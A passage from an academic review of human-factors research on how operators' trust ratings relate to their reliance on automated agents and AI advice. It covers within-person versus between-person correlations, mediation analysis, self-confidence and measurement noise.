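The correlations above compare different people. They don't show whether one person relies on an agent more when they trust it more, or whether a change that raises average trust, such as a better display, also raises average reliance. These three relationships can differ, as in this invented example with an agent that is 60% reliable one week and 90% the next.

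| Operator | Trust, week 1 | Trust, week 2 | Agreement, week 1 | Agreement, week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 30 | 50 | 80% | 90% |
| D | 50 | 70 | 70% | 80% |
| E | 70 | 90 | 60% | 70% |
| Average | 50 | 70 | 70% | 80% |

Within either week, trust and agreement have a correlation of −1 across operators. Perhaps E likes the agent but is skilled enough to overrule it often, while C dislikes it but has no better idea. Yet every operator agreed with the agent more in the week when they trusted it more, and the better agent raised both average trust and average agreement. A researcher who treated the six pairs of scores as coming from six separate people would get a correlation of −.45, which is not the answer to any of the three questions.

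Average trust ratings can also change when individuals' reliance does not. A friendlier voice might raise everyone's trust rating by ten points without changing any decisions, even if each operator still relied on the agent more after a run of good advice.

Changes in the agent's reliability usually move trust and reliance in the same direction. Patton and Wickens examined experiments that varied reliability and found that trust ratings rose about twice as fast as reliance. A person who judges advice case by case would show the same pattern, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that people fail to act on their trust. Operator A accepted 90% of correct recommendations and 40% of wrong ones. If A kept accepting them at those rates while the agent's reliability rose from 60% to 90%, A's agreement rate would rise 15 points, from 70% to 85%. A's trust rating would rise 30 points, twice as much,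 if it followed reliability exactly.

Whether one measure changes "twice as fast" as another also depends on the units. Suppose that trust rises from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale while agreement rises from 60% to 70%. As a share of each scale's range, trust has risen more, by 17% compared with 10%. But if the standard deviation across people is 1.2 points for trust ratings and 10 percentage points for agreement rates, agreement has risen more in standard deviations, by 1.0 compared with 0.8.

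Some experiments find a change in trust ratings or in reliance, but not both. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, reliance rose when the agent improved over the session and fell when it got worse, but trust ratings did not change in either group. Participants answered before and after seeing the agent's advice, and the researchers suspect that comparing the advice with their own first answers changed how participants saw the advice.

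In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, an explanation of the agent's advice about hostile ships raised trust from 5.03 to 5.49 out of 7 (*p* = .03) but did not reliably change agreement, which was 88% with the explanation and 86% without it. The explanation may also have affected behaviour, however. Judging from the published statistics, trust rose by 0.37 standard deviations and agreement by about 0.18, and the agreement estimate is too imprecise to rule out a true effect as large as the one on trust.

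### Does reliability affect reliance through trust?

An agent's reliability might raise trust, which then raises reliance. Or people might respond to reliability directly and report more trust as a by-product. Mediation analysis tries to separate the two by splitting the total effect of reliability on reliance:

$$\text{total effect} = c' + ab,$$

where *a* is the effect of reliability on trust, *b* is the relationship between trust and reliance when reliability is held constant, and *c′* is whatever remains. Suppose that a more reliable agent raises trust by 20 points and agreement by 15. If each extra point of trust goes with 0.3 points more agreement, then 20 × 0.3, or 6, of the 15 points run through trust.

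The effect of trust on reliance, *b*, is the hardest to establish because experimenters can assign people to a more or less reliable agent but can't assign them a level of trust. An operator who doubts their own ability may both rate the agent highly and accept its advice. This would make *b* positive even if raising trust alone had no effect on reliance. Reliance might also increase trust, since, as Sheridan suggested in 1989, people want to trust what they depend on.

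In *The Role of Trust as a Mediator Between System Characteristics and Response*, Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2015) had 44 participants fly a simulator while a signalling system, either 90% or 60% reliable, alerted them to problems. Trust partly accounted for the effect of reliability on how often participants agreed with the system, but not for its effect on reaction time. The researchers measured trust halfway through the session, which makes it less likely that later behaviour caused the ratings. However, some participants may have been inclined to agree from the start and rated their trust accordingly.

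*Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey, Bliss and colleagues, 2017) compared systems prone to false alarms with systems prone to misses, using 88 participants and the same two levels of reliability. False alarms reduced compliance, and trust accounted for part of that effect. Misses reduced reliance (in Meyer's sense), but the analysis favoured the conclusion that trust played no part. When the team analysed the three kinds of trust separately, they found effects running through trust only in the high-risk group. That fits Lee and See's definition, in which trust matters when a person is vulnerable. Half of the participants were in the high-risk group, according to Chancey's dissertation on the same experiment, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016). If the two types of system were also split evenly, each combination of risk and error type had only about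 22 people, so the difference between risk groups needs a larger test.

Yamani (2025), in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust in Highly Automated AAM*, describes an experiment by Jackson and colleagues in which trust again mediated the effect of errors on compliance but not on reliance. False alarms and misses lowered trust by similar amounts, but false alarms reduced compliance more than misses did, while misses had the larger effect on reliance. If trust had been the main cause of both behaviours, the two types of error should have had similar effects on each.

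*Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions* (Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, 2020) examined whether changes in a person's trust predict changes in that person's reliance. Thirty-two participants supervised a swarm of drones that recommended whether to collect each potential target. When the recommendations became more reliable, a person's trust rose, and this rise helped to predict how much more that person relied on them. Because the analysis compared each person with themselves, lasting differences between people, such as general confidence, cannot explain the link. This makes it better evidence than a correlation across people, although something else that changes from one mission to the next, such as how easy the task feels, could still affect both trust and reliance.

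Higher swarm reliability led participants to accept more of the swarm's correct recommendations but to reject fewer of the wrong ones. In a companion study by the same researchers, also with 32 participants, transparency varied as well. *The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction* (Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, 2020) found that higher trust went with more reliance and faster responses, whether the trust came from reliability or from transparency. But participants caught fewer errors when their trust came from reliability and more when it came from transparency. A trust score could thus predict how often someone accepts advice without indicating whether they accept wrong advice. In the first RoboLeader experiment, the group that caught the most errors reported the least trust.

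### Why ratings and choices differ

Lee and See held that trust guides reliance without determining it. Workload may also influence reliance, but the evidence is limited. Patton found only three usable studies that varied workload and measured both trust and behaviour, and their results conflicted. In one, trust and compliance were higher under a heavy workload, but reliance was higher under a light one. In another, neither trust nor reliance changed. In Patton's own experiments, people did not use automation more in a harder version of a warehouse task. In a ship-detection task with four levels of difficulty, use differed between the easiest and the hardest, and a follow-up found that how hard people felt the work was affected their use of automation.

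Self-confidence has better support as a factor in reliance. Two operators who both rate their trust at 70 may act differently if one rates their own ability at 50 and the other at 90, because only the first has reason to hand the task over. Researchers therefore subtract self-confidence from trust, and Patton found in all three experiments that this difference was related to how much people used the automation. The ship-detection experiment measured trust and self-confidence only at the end, so people may have adjusted their ratings to fit what they had done.

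In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, participants trusted the more accurate of two aids about as much as they trusted themselves, and the less accurate one much less. They also complied with and relied on the better aid more. The self-confidence account predicts this, but so does any account in which people prefer better aids. Feedback also increased compliance and reliance. One of Patton's 25 correlations (.31, with 80 people) comes from this experiment.

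Self-confidence is also easy to disturb. Moray and colleagues found that people felt more confident if they did the task by hand before using automation. But de Vries and colleagues found that trust exceeded self-confidence by less when automation came first, which suggests the opposite effect. Researchers who want to use the difference between trust and self-confidence as a predictor should at least vary the order.

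Hoff and Bashir, whose theory Patton discusses, expect trust and reliance to be less closely related when people have little freedom to decide or can't tell how much the automation is helping. For example, if the only choices are to accept a plan or miss a deadline, nearly everyone will accept the plan, leaving almost no variation in behaviour for trust ratings to predict.

Imprecise measurement makes this worse. If $k_T$ and $k_R$ are the consistencies of the trust and reliance measures, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for no noise, then

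$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{k_T\,k_R}.$$

Suppose that people's long-run agreement rates average 87% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With fifty trials per person, chance adds variation of about 5 points, so the reliability of the observed rates, $k_R$, is only about .28. If the trust questionnaire is as consistent as the Jian scale in McGrath and colleagues' studies (.94), the observed correlation would be about half the true one. An observed correlation of .15 could then reflect a true correlation of about .30. It could reflect a true correlation of .70 only if $k_R$ were about .05, in which case nearly all the variation in observed agreement rates would be due to chance. Noise can therefore explain part of why trust and reliance correlate so weakly, but probably not most of it.

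The two measures also differ in scope. A trust questionnaire measures trust in the agent in general, whereas an acceptance is a response to one recommendation. An operator who trusts the agent will still reject a plan that sends a boat through a minefield. In *Why not both?* (2023), an experiment on AI advice, trust was 5.51% higher on trials where people switched to another answer, while reliance was 33.11% higher. Part of that difference arises because the researchers had sorted the trials by switching, which is itself a sign of reliance. A fairer comparison would be to ask people before each decision how likely the recommendation is to be right, and test how well their answers predict whether they accept it. If these answers predict acceptance well and the general ratings don't, the general ratings were too broad.

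### What trust ratings may still be good for

Researchers who continue to measure trust can reply that accepting single recommendations is the wrong measure of reliance, because reliance takes different forms in different situations. *How Can I Trust You?* notes that drivers can rely on an automated car by leaving the system switched on and watching the road less. Neither behavior involves accepting a recommendation. On this view, trust should matter most where use is voluntary, because people can leave an agent they distrust switched off.

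Muir and Moray found a strong relationship between operators' trust in automation and their use of it. Operators used automation they trusted, did the work by hand when they distrusted it, and monitored it less the more they trusted it. Muir and Moray concluded that trust ratings could help predict how people divide tasks between themselves and a machine.

The correlations across people don't support this reply. The six for voluntary use average only .07, less than those for compliance or reliance, although each is based on at most 23 people. Results for trust minus self-confidence are more encouraging, which suggests that researchers who want to predict voluntary use should measure people's self-confidence as well as their trust in the agent.

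The evidence on adoption, the decision to start using a system, is mostly stated intentions. McGrath and colleagues' readers said they would use the assistants they trusted, but they were not offered one. A study could ask people to rate an agent and then record who keeps it switched on over the following months.

Patton gives another reason to measure trust, which holds even if trust doesn't predict reliance. Two operators under a heavy workload may accept the same recommendations from the same agent, one because they trust it and the other because they have no time to do anything else. A log of acceptances would show no difference between them, but the second may be under more stress and keep glancing at the agent, with less attention left for other tasks.
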